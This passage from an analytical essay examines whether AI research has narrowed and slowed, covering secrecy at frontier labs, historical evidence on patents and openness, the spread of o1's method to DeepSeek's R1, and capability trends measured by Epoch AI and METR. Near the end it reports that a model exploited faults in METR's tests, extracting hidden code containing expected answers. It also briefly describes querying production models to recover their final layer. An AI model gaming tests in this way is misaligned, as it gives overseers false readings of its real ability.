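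Lu and colleagues also found that 54 percent of researchers' moves between subfields ended in AI. This figure is less striking than it sounds because they used only three subfields and AI accounts for more than half of recent papers. The steady net inflow of researchers into AI is better evidence that the field was drawing people away from theory and computer systems.

Lu and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that each breakthrough uses up ideas faster than the last. They treated each noun that appeared in at least ten papers in two successive years as an idea, and counted it as inactive after three years' absence. New ideas surged after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, but each time the number of active ideas later fell below a standard growth curve, more sharply after the Transformer. They say it is too early to be sure about the period since 2022. Nouns are also a crude measure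 of ideas, since the count includes new names for old techniques but misses new proofs about familiar ones.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts topics in 80,814 papers from five of the main AI conferences. The last column below is the total minus the papers on each of the two topics. It is a minimum because papers that cover both are subtracted twice.

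| Year | All papers | Language models | Diffusion models | Neither topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 8,733 | under 340 | about 128 | at least 8,265 |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | about 757 | at least 10,420 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | about 2,101 | at least 13,979 |

The share of papers on neither topic fell from about 95 percent to a little over 70 percent, but their number grew by at least 60 percent. The counts rely on keywords, so they miss some papers that use language models without naming them. Even so, the table is hard to reconcile with Chollet's remark that everyone was "just doing LLMs". Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, spread as abruptly as language models did, so the boom in language models did not keep researchers from taking up another family of methods.

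Chollet said that AI progressed faster in 2015 and 2016 than in 2024, even though a thousand times fewer people worked on it, because they explored more directions. Taken literally, his figure weakens the argument, because if the field had grown a thousandfold and 99 percent of it worked on language models, the other 1 percent would still be ten times as large as the whole field had been.

*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found fewer papers in 2022–2024 than in 2019–2021 on some older subjects: classical statistical inference, the theory of fairness, the training of deep networks and learning from graphs. Seven of the ten fastest-growing topics were in computer vision. For someone who thinks the next advance will come from theory, the decline in these older subjects is more worrying than the rise of language models.

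The diversity of AI research stopped growing, or began to fall, between 2015 and 2017, before language models were a big business. The narrowing began with the success of deep learning and the Transformer, and university researchers took part in it without having anything to sell. Product pressure may have reinforced it, but the studies of papers don't show this, and they can't show what companies explore in secret.

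The evidence supports premise 3 only in part. A smaller share of published research now explores alternatives, but the total amount of such research has probably grown, and nobody has shown that the field finds fewer new methods as a result. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) says that "homogeneity kills research", which goes well beyond what these studies found.

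### Start-ups for long-term research

Some researchers who wanted to work on other methods have left the large labs and raised their own money. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI's only stated goal is to build a safe AI system far more capable than people. Sutskever told Patel that staying out of the market spares SSI the "rat race", in which companies must make difficult trade-offs to keep up with rivals.

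SSI has raised a great deal of money without a product. Investors valued it at $5 billion in September 2024 and at $32 billion in spring 2025. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, bought a substantial stake in July 2026. SSI said the deal would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (智东西, 2026) reports that SSI had raised $7 billion before the deal and that press reports put Nvidia's investment at $5 billion. Only 33 people on LinkedIn listed SSI as their employer.

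SSI is even more secretive than the large labs. It published no research in its first two years, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). When Patel asked how models might learn as reliably as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026) reports that Nvidia had a rare look at the company's work before investing. In August 2026 one investor said SSI planned to release its first model that month, and Globes also expected an announcement soon (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026).

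LeCun's AMI Labs, based in Paris, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would publish papers and release much of its code. If it does, outsiders will be able to learn from its failures as well as its successes.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind early in 2026 after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first round at a $5.1 billion valuation, Nolan reports. Silver has argued that AI should learn mainly from its own experience rather than from human-written text. In August, Google's long-time chief scientist Jeff Dean left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start Discovery Loop. Both companies are too young for their results to show whether product work narrows the search for new methods.

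### Can venture capital replace what large labs drop?

SSI, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have together raised about $14 billion, if the reported figure for Nvidia is right. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Sutskever argues that such comparisons are misleading, because the large companies use much of their compute to answer customers and much of their researchers' time to work on product features.

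He has a point, but the large labs still have far more to spend. In November 2025 Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever answered that OpenAI divides its compute among many projects. If SSI had planned to spend its $3 billion over three years, OpenAI could have matched it by devoting about a fifth of its experiment budget to unusual ideas. But a start-up can spend that much on a single unusual idea, which OpenAI probably wouldn't have done.

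The start-ups are weaker as a source of variety. Meta's research lab once spread about 1,000 employees over many fields. A start-up with a few dozen people will usually pursue one main idea, so four start-ups may add only four ideas. Investors also gave these sums to some of the most famous researchers in the field. A doctoral student with an equally good but stranger idea could not raise $1 billion, and would have had a better chance of pursuing it at a lab like Meta's in its early years.

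Investors will also want a return eventually. Sutskever conceded that SSI might sell something earlier than planned, either because its research took too long or because people benefit from having powerful AI in use. A start-up that begins to sell a model will face the same quarterly race Tworek complained about.

Funding for these companies also depends on the boom in language models. Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have both invested in SSI, and both profit from the demand for AI chips. In that sense, the boom is helping to fund the search for a successor to language models. But if language models stopped improving, their investors might lose money and become more cautious. Funding for alternatives could then fall when the field most needed them.

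## Does closed publication slow the spread of ideas?

Because Safe Superintelligence keeps its research secret, another lab trying the same approach would have to repeat its failed experiments. Premise 4 of the argument is that outsiders miss results like these or have to redo the work to find them. The damage to the field depends on how long the results stay secret and who learns them in the meantime.

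### Five labs and 300 ideas

Here is an illustrative calculation. Suppose five equal labs each have 20 useful ideas a year, all different. After three years they have had 300 ideas, 60 at each lab. A lab can use its own 60, plus as many of the other 240 as it learns about. Let s be the share of ideas that labs publish, d the delay before publication in years, and r the chance that a lab gets a withheld idea anyway, by finding it independently or hearing about it. The number of ideas each lab can use after three years is then

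60 + 80s(3 − d) + 240(1 − s)r.

| Share published | Delay | Chance of getting a withheld idea anyway | Ideas each lab can use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | none | not relevant | 300 |
| 100% | 1 year | not relevant | 220 |
| 50% | none | 0% | 180 |
| 10% | none | 0% | 84 |
| 10% | none | 50% | 192 |
| 10% | none | 80% | 257 |

A one-year publication delay leaves each lab 80 ideas short, however long the labs continue. Permanently withholding half of all ideas leaves each lab 120 short after three years, and the shortfall grows by 40 every year after that. In the long run, a delay is therefore much less harmful than permanent secrecy.

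Leaks and rediscovery matter even more. Labs that publish only a tenth of their ideas, but have an 80 percent chance of getting each unpublished idea through a leak or rediscovery, are better off than labs that publish everything a year late.

The formula assumes that rediscovering an idea takes no work. If finding a rival's idea again takes as much work as finding a new one, rediscovery adds nothing to a lab's stock of ideas. A lab that publishes and reads a tenth of ideas would then stay at about 84, and the five labs together would have fewer than 300 different ones. Overhearing an idea takes much less work than finding it again.

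The calculation also assumes a fixed 20 ideas a year. Openness should raise that number because researchers build on each other's results. But a company that expects rivals to copy its work may do less research. Most of the evidence on the first effect comes from older technologies.

### When the rules on secrecy changed

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep secret about 11,200 patent applications on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so the wait to disclose an invention could range from months for an inventor who applied in 1945 to five years for one who applied in 1940.

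Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to estimate how secrecy affected follow-on innovation. Gross compared secret patents with open ones of the same year and technology, and looked at how the gap changed between 1940 and 1945. A simple comparison of secret and open patents would be misleading because officials chose important inventions to keep secret, and these later received over 1.5 times as many citations as similar patents.

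Among inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive any later citation than those from 1940, after this adjustment. They also received about 1.65 times as many citations. Applications that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy was responsible. The gap was largest in citations from inventions that came three or four years later, then faded. Inventors seem to have lost a few years of follow-on work but did not forget the original inventions. Gross detected no effect on a patent's chance of becoming highly cited, so secrecy may have done less harm to the most important ideas.

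Gross also found no effect of secrecy on citations to patents held by wartime contractors. Contractors could ask for permission to show a secret invention to military suppliers, and this may have been enough for others to build on it. Contractors are the closest parallel to frontier labs, whose researchers also learn a good deal about each other's work that the public doesn't. But contractors also had a government customer, so sharing may not fully explain the result.

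The wartime orders were in some ways much harsher than corporate secrecy. Inventors could not get a patent while an order was in force, and they could be imprisoned for two years for disclosing their inventions. Some could not sell their inventions. Du Pont's chemical catalogues of 1944 and 1946 included almost none of the new terms from secret patents. OpenAI, by contrast, can sell access to a model while hiding how it works, and its employees can leave for a competitor. But the wartime secrets became public on a fixed date, whereas nobody can force OpenAI to reveal how it trained GPT-4.

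The second case concerns research tools. DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for genetically engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted to use such mice had to buy costly licences and report to the company every year. After DuPont made agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999, academics only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

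*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared 130 of these mice with 2,041 that scientists had produced in other ways. Each mouse had its own paper, which biologists usually cite when they use the mouse. Citations to the papers on the 130 mice rose 30 percent relative to the comparison group. The increase was 22 percent in the first three years after an adjustment period and 43 percent later.

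Newcomers accounted for most of the rise. Citations by senior authors who had never cited a given mouse before rose by 38 percent, while those by existing users rose by 13 percent, an increase that could have been due to chance. The newcomers also extended the research to new subjects. DuPont's restrictions had apparently mattered more to people with an untested idea than to those who already had the mice and a proven use for them. In the final version of the study, Murray and colleagues found that easier access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

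The papers describing these mice were already public, and only access to the animals changed. The nearest equivalent in AI is releasing a model's weights, because a small lab that has read about a model but can't run it is much like a biologist without the mouse. The finding about newcomers probably carries over to open weights. The finding that scientists kept producing new mice is less relevant to companies, because academics are rewarded when others use their work, while a company may lose customers if others use its work.

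The third case was a change in American patent law. The patent office used to publish an application only when it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. For applications filed from 29 November 2000, it generally had to publish after 18 months. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change, warning that it would stifle invention, according to a summary of the research on CEPR's website.

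*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compares 316,563 American patents with European twins covering the same inventions. Europe already published applications after 18 months, so the twins show what would have happened without the American law that introduced the same practice. After the law, the American patents received 14.7 percent more citations over ten years relative to their twins, and their first citation came about 25 percent sooner. Very similar patents became less common, while patents in more distant but related fields overlapped more. This suggests that inventors duplicated less work and drew more on ideas from more distant fields.

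Patents by foreign inventors gained the most citations, presumably because American inventors had fewer other ways to hear about foreign work. Publication therefore seems to have mattered more where informal contact was weak. It also helped inventors find business partners. Hegde and Luo found in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (2018) that the same law brought biomedical licensing deals forward by about ten months.

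The fall in duplicated work is the most relevant of these results to AI, where a failed training run can cost millions of dollars. The effect on research spending is the least relevant. Companies whose patents appeared about 16 months sooner than others' raised their research and development spending by 4 percent, but they still had legal protection and could even claim royalties from anyone who used an invention between publication and grant. A lab that publishes a training method early gives it to its rivals without that protection.

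The study also allows a rough estimate of an embargo's effect. In its final version, Hegde and colleagues found that publication came about a year and a half earlier on average. If the effect were proportional to the delay, Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers would reduce follow-on work on those papers by around 5 percent. The true reduction is probably larger, because six months is a much larger part of a method's useful life in AI than in most patented technologies.

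### Can early sharing narrow the search?

A randomised experiment complicates the case for openness. *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2014) reports a two-week contest in which 733 programmers, mathematicians and scientists tried to improve a biology algorithm. The researchers randomly divided the contestants into groups that competed separately for cash prizes. In some groups, everyone could see and reuse each trial solution as soon as its author submitted it, while in others solutions stayed private until the contest ended.

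When contestants shared their work immediately, they produced better solutions at lower cost. But according to the Innovation Growth Lab, they put in less effort, since others could use their work to overtake them, and they tried fewer approaches. Many improved on the leading solution instead of looking for a different one. Boudreau and Lakhani had few separate groups to compare, and they warn that the better results may not hold elsewhere.

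This seems to contradict the mouse study, in which openness led to more varied research. The results probably differ because the biologists needed a tool to study many questions of their own, while the contestants all had the same goal and so had good reason to copy whoever was ahead.

Frontier labs are more like the contestants, because they compete on many of the same tests. If they published every method immediately, they might become even more alike. The Innovation Growth Lab suggests that early sharing is most useful when people already know an effective solution, and that waiting may be better when they don't. For AI, that would mean sharing improvements to language models quickly, while letting teams that are looking for a replacement work separately for a time. It would not justify permanent secrecy, because all the groups in the experiment eventually shared their solutions.

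### Does secrecy harm the company that keeps the secret?

In the five-lab calculation, a lab's own secrecy does it no harm, and it suffers only if other labs also withhold their work. Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who had run an industrial research laboratory, disagreed, arguing in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that secret peacetime military projects make worse technical decisions than open ones.

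Kantrowitz started from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as trial and the elimination of error, and argued that secrecy interferes with both. People in a hierarchy rarely accept a really new idea until its inventor has won support outside the hierarchy, which someone in a secret project can't seek. Errors are also harder to remove. Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished errors", which protect someone's money or prestige. Opponents of a cherished error can attack it in journals and meetings when the science is open, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political battle in scientific language, and the more powerful side wins.

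Kantrowitz also thought that people learn over time to use secrecy to hide waste and advance their careers. He made two exceptions. Secrecy does less harm to small, well-understood advances because they need little trial and error. A new organisation in an emergency, such as the scientific bodies the United States created for the Second World War, can also work well in secret for a while because bad habits take time to spread.

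Kantrowitz's main example was cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, had objected to open research on codes because it might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that the agency must believe a few academics could find things that large secret organisations abroad had missed. If so, those academics might also find things the agency had missed.

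The history of cryptography also supplies a counterexample to this argument. In 1994, the IBM cryptographer Don Coppersmith revealed that IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking codes, by 1974, and that the agency had known about it too. Academics published it only around 1990, so a secret organisation more than 20 years old had stayed well ahead of open science.

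Joseph and Poznansky (2024) argue in *Secret Innovation* that secrecy sometimes helps new ideas. Suppose a pilot study has a 10 percent chance of showing that a strange idea is worth 50 units to the organisation. A manager who would suffer 6 units of blame for approving it should refuse, since the expected gain is only 5. A researcher who would suffer only 4 units should run the pilot quietly and tell the manager only if it works. The manager may prefer not to know. Joseph and Poznansky use this model to explain how the CIA developed CORONA, an early spy satellite, but also how it pursued MKULTRA, its notorious attempt at mind control.

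This kind of secrecy is between colleagues, whereas Kantrowitz was writing mainly about secrecy towards the public. A lab could publish nothing and still let its own researchers argue freely. Hiding work from managers is also difficult when an experiment needs thousands of chips, and OpenAI's researchers have to apply for computing credits. Joseph and Poznansky's mechanism is therefore more plausible for small experiments, such as the rogue projects LeCun advised managers to hide.

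The history of scaling laws fits Kantrowitz's account of how openness removes errors. In 2020, OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training data. Under this rule, a lab with ten times more compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger but use only about 1.8 times more data. In 2022, DeepMind showed that size and data should grow about equally. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, beat its earlier model with 280 billion, using about the same compute. DeepMind could check the rule because OpenAI had published it, and by publishing the correction, DeepMind let the rest of the field stop wasting compute. However, this was an ordinary error that a secretive lab might also have found.

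Jerry Tworek's dispute with OpenAI's chief scientist is the sort of disagreement Kantrowitz had in mind, since outsiders could not judge the technical arguments, but that doesn't show that politics decided it. Customers can compare AI companies' models within days of release, a test that secret military projects often lack. Llama 4's poor reception, for example, was hard for Meta's managers to explain away. But customers can't test a method that a lab never tried, so a lab's mistaken belief that the method is hopeless could last much longer.

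The leading American labs have become more secretive and have stayed at or near the front, which is some evidence that secrecy has not badly hurt them. Kantrowitz could answer that they are still in the early period when secrecy works, and this is hard to refute because he did not say how long that period lasts. His claim would look stronger if the most secretive labs began to repeat mistakes that more open ones had corrected.

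### Researchers who change employers

People who move between labs know things that papers usually leave out, such as which experiments failed and which details mattered. For example, Nolan reports that Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the Transformer and was co-leading Gemini, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026. Shazeer could not legally take Google's code or documents with him, but he kept the knowledge he had gained from years of working there.

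Hiring spreads ideas unevenly because it tends to help whichever lab researchers most want to join. According to Zeki's data, in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. A lab with 22 arrivals for each departure learns a lot about its rivals' methods and gives away little about its own. Published papers would instead help labs that are behind.

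Secrecy may also cause some of these moves. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's recruiting got worse at about the time it tightened its publication rules. If researchers leave because they can't publish, secrecy may end up spreading a lab's ideas to its rivals. But the only evidence here is the timing, and competitors were also offering large pay packages and shares ahead of a stock-market listing.

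DeepMind can slow the loss of ideas to competitors with non-compete clauses, which stop departing staff from joining a competitor for a time. Its Californian rivals lack this option. Many DeepMind staff work in London, and British courts enforce these clauses if they are a reasonable way to protect the employer's business. Former employees told Business Insider that DeepMind often imposed six-month clauses on people working on projects such as Gemini and clauses of up to a year on senior researchers, according to TechSpot. Some receive full pay while they wait. Google says it uses the clauses selectively, the Sustainability Times reports. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, wrote that employees contacted him "in despair" every week to ask how to escape them.

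California has long refused to enforce noncompete clauses against employees. In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian argued that frequent job changes and informal talk between engineers helped Silicon Valley overtake the computer industry around Boston. Ronald Gilson, a law professor, later attributed much of that mobility to California's refusal to enforce noncompetes. DeepMind's use of noncompetes may therefore slow the spread of its ideas more than its embargo on papers does, since a researcher can tell a new employer about many projects that would never have become papers.

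The British government considered changing the law on non-compete clauses in late 2025. Its options included limiting them to a few months, banning them completely, and banning them only for workers below a certain salary, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). The last option would probably do nothing for AI researchers, because most of them earn too much.

Even in California, a company can sue over trade secrets, which are valuable confidential information that it has taken reasonable steps to protect. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring Li, another engineer and a finance executive to obtain xAI's source code and data-centre information. OpenAI denied wanting anyone's secrets and called the suit harassment.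 That September, the data-labelling company Scale AI also sued a competitor, Mercor, over documents that a former employee had allegedly taken.

These suits are weak evidence of how research ideas spread. The allegations are about copied files, and the information about data centres and Scale's customers has little to do with new methods. A researcher can remember that an approach failed and steer a new employer away from it without leaving a file for a court to examine. The threat of a suit may still make people more careful about what they tell new colleagues.

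### From o1 to R1

The method behind OpenAI's o1 is the clearest case of a secret spreading. OpenAI withheld the details of the method and hid most of the model's raw chains of thought from users, partly to keep competitors from training on them.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Reuters reports on an OpenAI project called Q*, which had solved some school mathematics problems |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO |
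| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 and releases a preview |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek lets people try a preview of its own reasoning model |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1's weights and a paper on its method |

DeepSeek had a working rival 69 days after OpenAI announced o1, and published the method and weights for R1 after 130 days. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a set of problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest, and o1 scored 79.2 percent.

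The central method was simple. DeepSeek gave a language model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and GRPO compared every answer's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose one of four answers is right and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the right answer. In one experiment, this training raised a model's score on the mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71 percent without any human-written examples of reasoning. DeepSeek added a small set of examples before training R1 itself, mainly to make its reasoning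 easier to read.

DeepSeek caught up quickly because it had GRPO seven months before o1 appeared, it already had a strong base model, and it learned from OpenAI's announcement that large-scale reinforcement learning worked. OpenAI also reported that its model did better with more of this training and with more time to think. This information was valuable because a lab will spend much more on an approach that it knows someone else has made work. In the five-lab calculation, the announcement made rediscovery easier.

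DeepSeek may also have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of this, but OpenAI's Mark Chen also acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Both statements could be true, so it is unclear how much of the four months' work was rediscovery.

The interval also depends on the starting date. If OpenAI had the main idea by the time Reuters reported on Q*, the idea took 14 months to become public rather than four. The report did not describe the method, so OpenAI may have worked out much of it later. In the calculation, each lab could use about 273 of the 300 ideas after three years if every idea reached rivals after four months, and about 207 if the delay were 14 months.

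One quick success is also a biased sample, because outsiders can't measure how long secrets last when nobody has discovered or revealed them. They know how long this one lasted because a rival matched the result and published its method. GPT-4 took longer to match. Nearly a year after OpenAI announced it, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and reported that it beat GPT-4's published scores on common tests. Some of that time presumably went on raising money and getting chips, which a paper on GPT-4's methods would not have provided.

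DeepSeek's paper also helped researchers, especially those outside large labs. It reported that tree search and rewarding each step of the reasoning, two more complicated approaches, had not worked well. Both had been popular guesses about how o1 worked, so the secrecy had probably led some researchers to pursue the wrong methods. Four days after the release, a team led by Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, said it had reproduced the basic effect in a number game for less than $30. For researchers with so little money, the four months of secrecy ended through a published paper rather than a leak.

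### Weights, products and conversation

Open weights let other developers copy a model's design, and a good technical report explains the reasons for it. Moonshot AI built Kimi K2 in 2025 with a design very similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, whose weights and report were public. The training of DeepSeek's R1 was harder to copy because DeepSeek had left out data and code. Within about a week of R1's release, Hugging Face started an open project to reconstruct them.

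A closed product reveals less, though it may reveal more than its maker intends. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues sent carefully chosen queries to OpenAI's models and used the numerical scores returned to recover the whole final layer of two older, smaller models for under $20. The layer revealed the models' width, but training a similar model would require knowing far more than that. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

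Competitors can also train a model to imitate the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation. This copies some of what the rival's model can do without showing how its maker achieved it. Distillation can therefore help a lab catch up, but it is much less useful than a paper for finding the next method.

Informal talk is probably important and is the hardest channel to measure. Researchers at rival labs used to study or work together, and they still meet at conferences and parties. Boudreau and Lakhani cite studies of similar exchanges in other industries, in which inventors told one another about unfinished work on blast furnaces, steam pumps in Cornish mines and early aircraft. In the 1980s, Eric von Hippel of MIT found that engineers at competing American steel mills regularly helped each other with technical problems, usually when they expected help in return and sharing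 the information would do their employer little harm.

If AI researchers follow the same rule, they will trade small practical tips easily and guard the few methods that give their lab a lead. They will also have less reason to talk to someone who has nothing to offer.

### Who is left out

When ideas travel by hiring and conversation, frontier labs lose access to far fewer ideas than everyone else does. In the five-lab calculation, suppose the labs publish a tenth of their ideas and each lab has an 80 percent chance of learning any unpublished idea from another lab. Each lab can then use about 257 of the 300 ideas, 14 percent fewer than with full openness. A university group that relies on publications can use only 30, which is 90 percent fewer.

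Universities can sometimes learn from a researcher who returns from industry, but they can't afford to hire one for every secret. Small companies and researchers in countries without a frontier lab have the same problem. Closed publication also puts people who can't move for family or visa reasons at a disadvantage, because they could read a published paper without moving. Even researchers who do move may be unable to discuss what they know with former colleagues at universities.

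The historical cases suggest that these losses matter. Newcomers accounted for most of the extra research on engineered mice, and earlier publication benefited patents by foreigners most. Secrecy orders in the Second World War hurt small firms more than large ones. Gross points out that established firms may even gain from secrecy, because it also holds back potential competitors.

Premise 4 is therefore much stronger for outsiders than for the leading labs. Whether the loss slows fundamental progress depends on how often outsiders would have found something the labs missed. They have done so before. FlashAttention came from researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo, who could speed up the Transformer because Google had published the design five years earlier.

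## How fast have capabilities advanced since 2023?

AI models have kept improving since the leading labs stopped publishing their methods, and by most measures they have improved faster since 2024 than before. This is evidence against any claim that research has stalled, but much weaker evidence against the claim that research would have gone faster with more openness and less product work.

### One score from many tests

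A single test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a technique borrowed from exam marking. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

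1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take a = 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance, and one more unit of ability raises that to 73 percent. For a model already four units above the question, another unit raises the chance only from 98 to 99 percent. Easy questions thus reveal little about strong models, and the index relies on harder ones to rank them.

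The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. These five models each had the best public score when they came out:

| Release | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

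Epoch fitted one line to the best models without reasoning training, which rises by 6 points a year, and another to the best reasoning models, which rises by 14. If the older trend had continued, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 144, and reaching Fable 5's score would have taken almost three more years. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later reached 166, close to the newer trend. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places.

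The date of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. An Epoch AI analysis that looked for a single break put it in April 2024, with progress 90 percent faster afterwards. If that date is right, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI didn't announce o1 until five months later. But Epoch acknowledges that the real acceleration may have been more gradual than a single break implies. In April 2026, Epoch compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. Separate lines for the two kinds of model did best overall, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well.

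Progress sped up on three of the four measures in that analysis. Those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can use reinforcement learning. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Progress on WeirdML followed a single straight line, but Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change in pace.

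Whether progress is "twice as fast" also depends on the scale. If models go from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks to four-hour tasks in equal periods, progress is accelerating when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings. Even if the index ranks models quite well, a ten-point gain may not mean the same thing at 130 as at 155.

### The length of tasks that models complete

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit. Skilled people attempt each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures and finds the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. In a simplified version, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

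1 / (1 + t/h),

where h is the time horizon. With a horizon of 8 hours, the model would complete 80 percent of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the work is, and the model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person.

METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 196 days over the whole record (about 3.6-fold growth a year) but every 131 days since 2023 (about 6.9-fold). METR updated its tests in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours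 and 17 minutes in August 2025. Going from there to a 40-hour week takes a little over four doublings, which fits the new rate, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

Individual estimates are very imprecise. Understanding AI pointed out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could do some of METR's hardest tasks. At one doubling every 131 days, that interval spans about 16 months of progress. By May 2026, METR was warning that its older tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Cheating also complicates the estimates. METR (2026) found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited faults in the tests, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

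The tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people METR timed had no earlier experience of the project, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. A model with a one-week horizon can therefore complete, about half the time, well-specified work that would take a newcomer a week, which is much less than replacing an experienced colleague for a week.

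### The compute needed for a fixed result

Neither measure separates better methods from more computing power, and the argument about fundamental research concerns methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) isolated the contribution of methods, using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. A halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed that efficiency was by then improving about fourfold a year.

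Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4 gives a rough check on the period after 2023. DeepSeek reports that its model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's compute, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵, about six times as much. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored 133 on Epoch's index, against GPT-4's 126. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halved every eight months, it would have fallen by a factor of about six in that time. Since DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher, the true gain was probably larger, but one pair of models can't establish a trend, especially when the compute for one of them is an estimate.

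Gains from compute and from better methods multiply. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year. If methods also make each unit of compute 2.8 times as useful each year, "effective compute" grows about 11-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, compute accounts for 57 percent of that growth and methods for 43 percent. Using the ends of Ho and colleagues' range, compute's share could be from 45 to 70 percent. They too concluded that compute contributed more than methods between 2012 and 2023.

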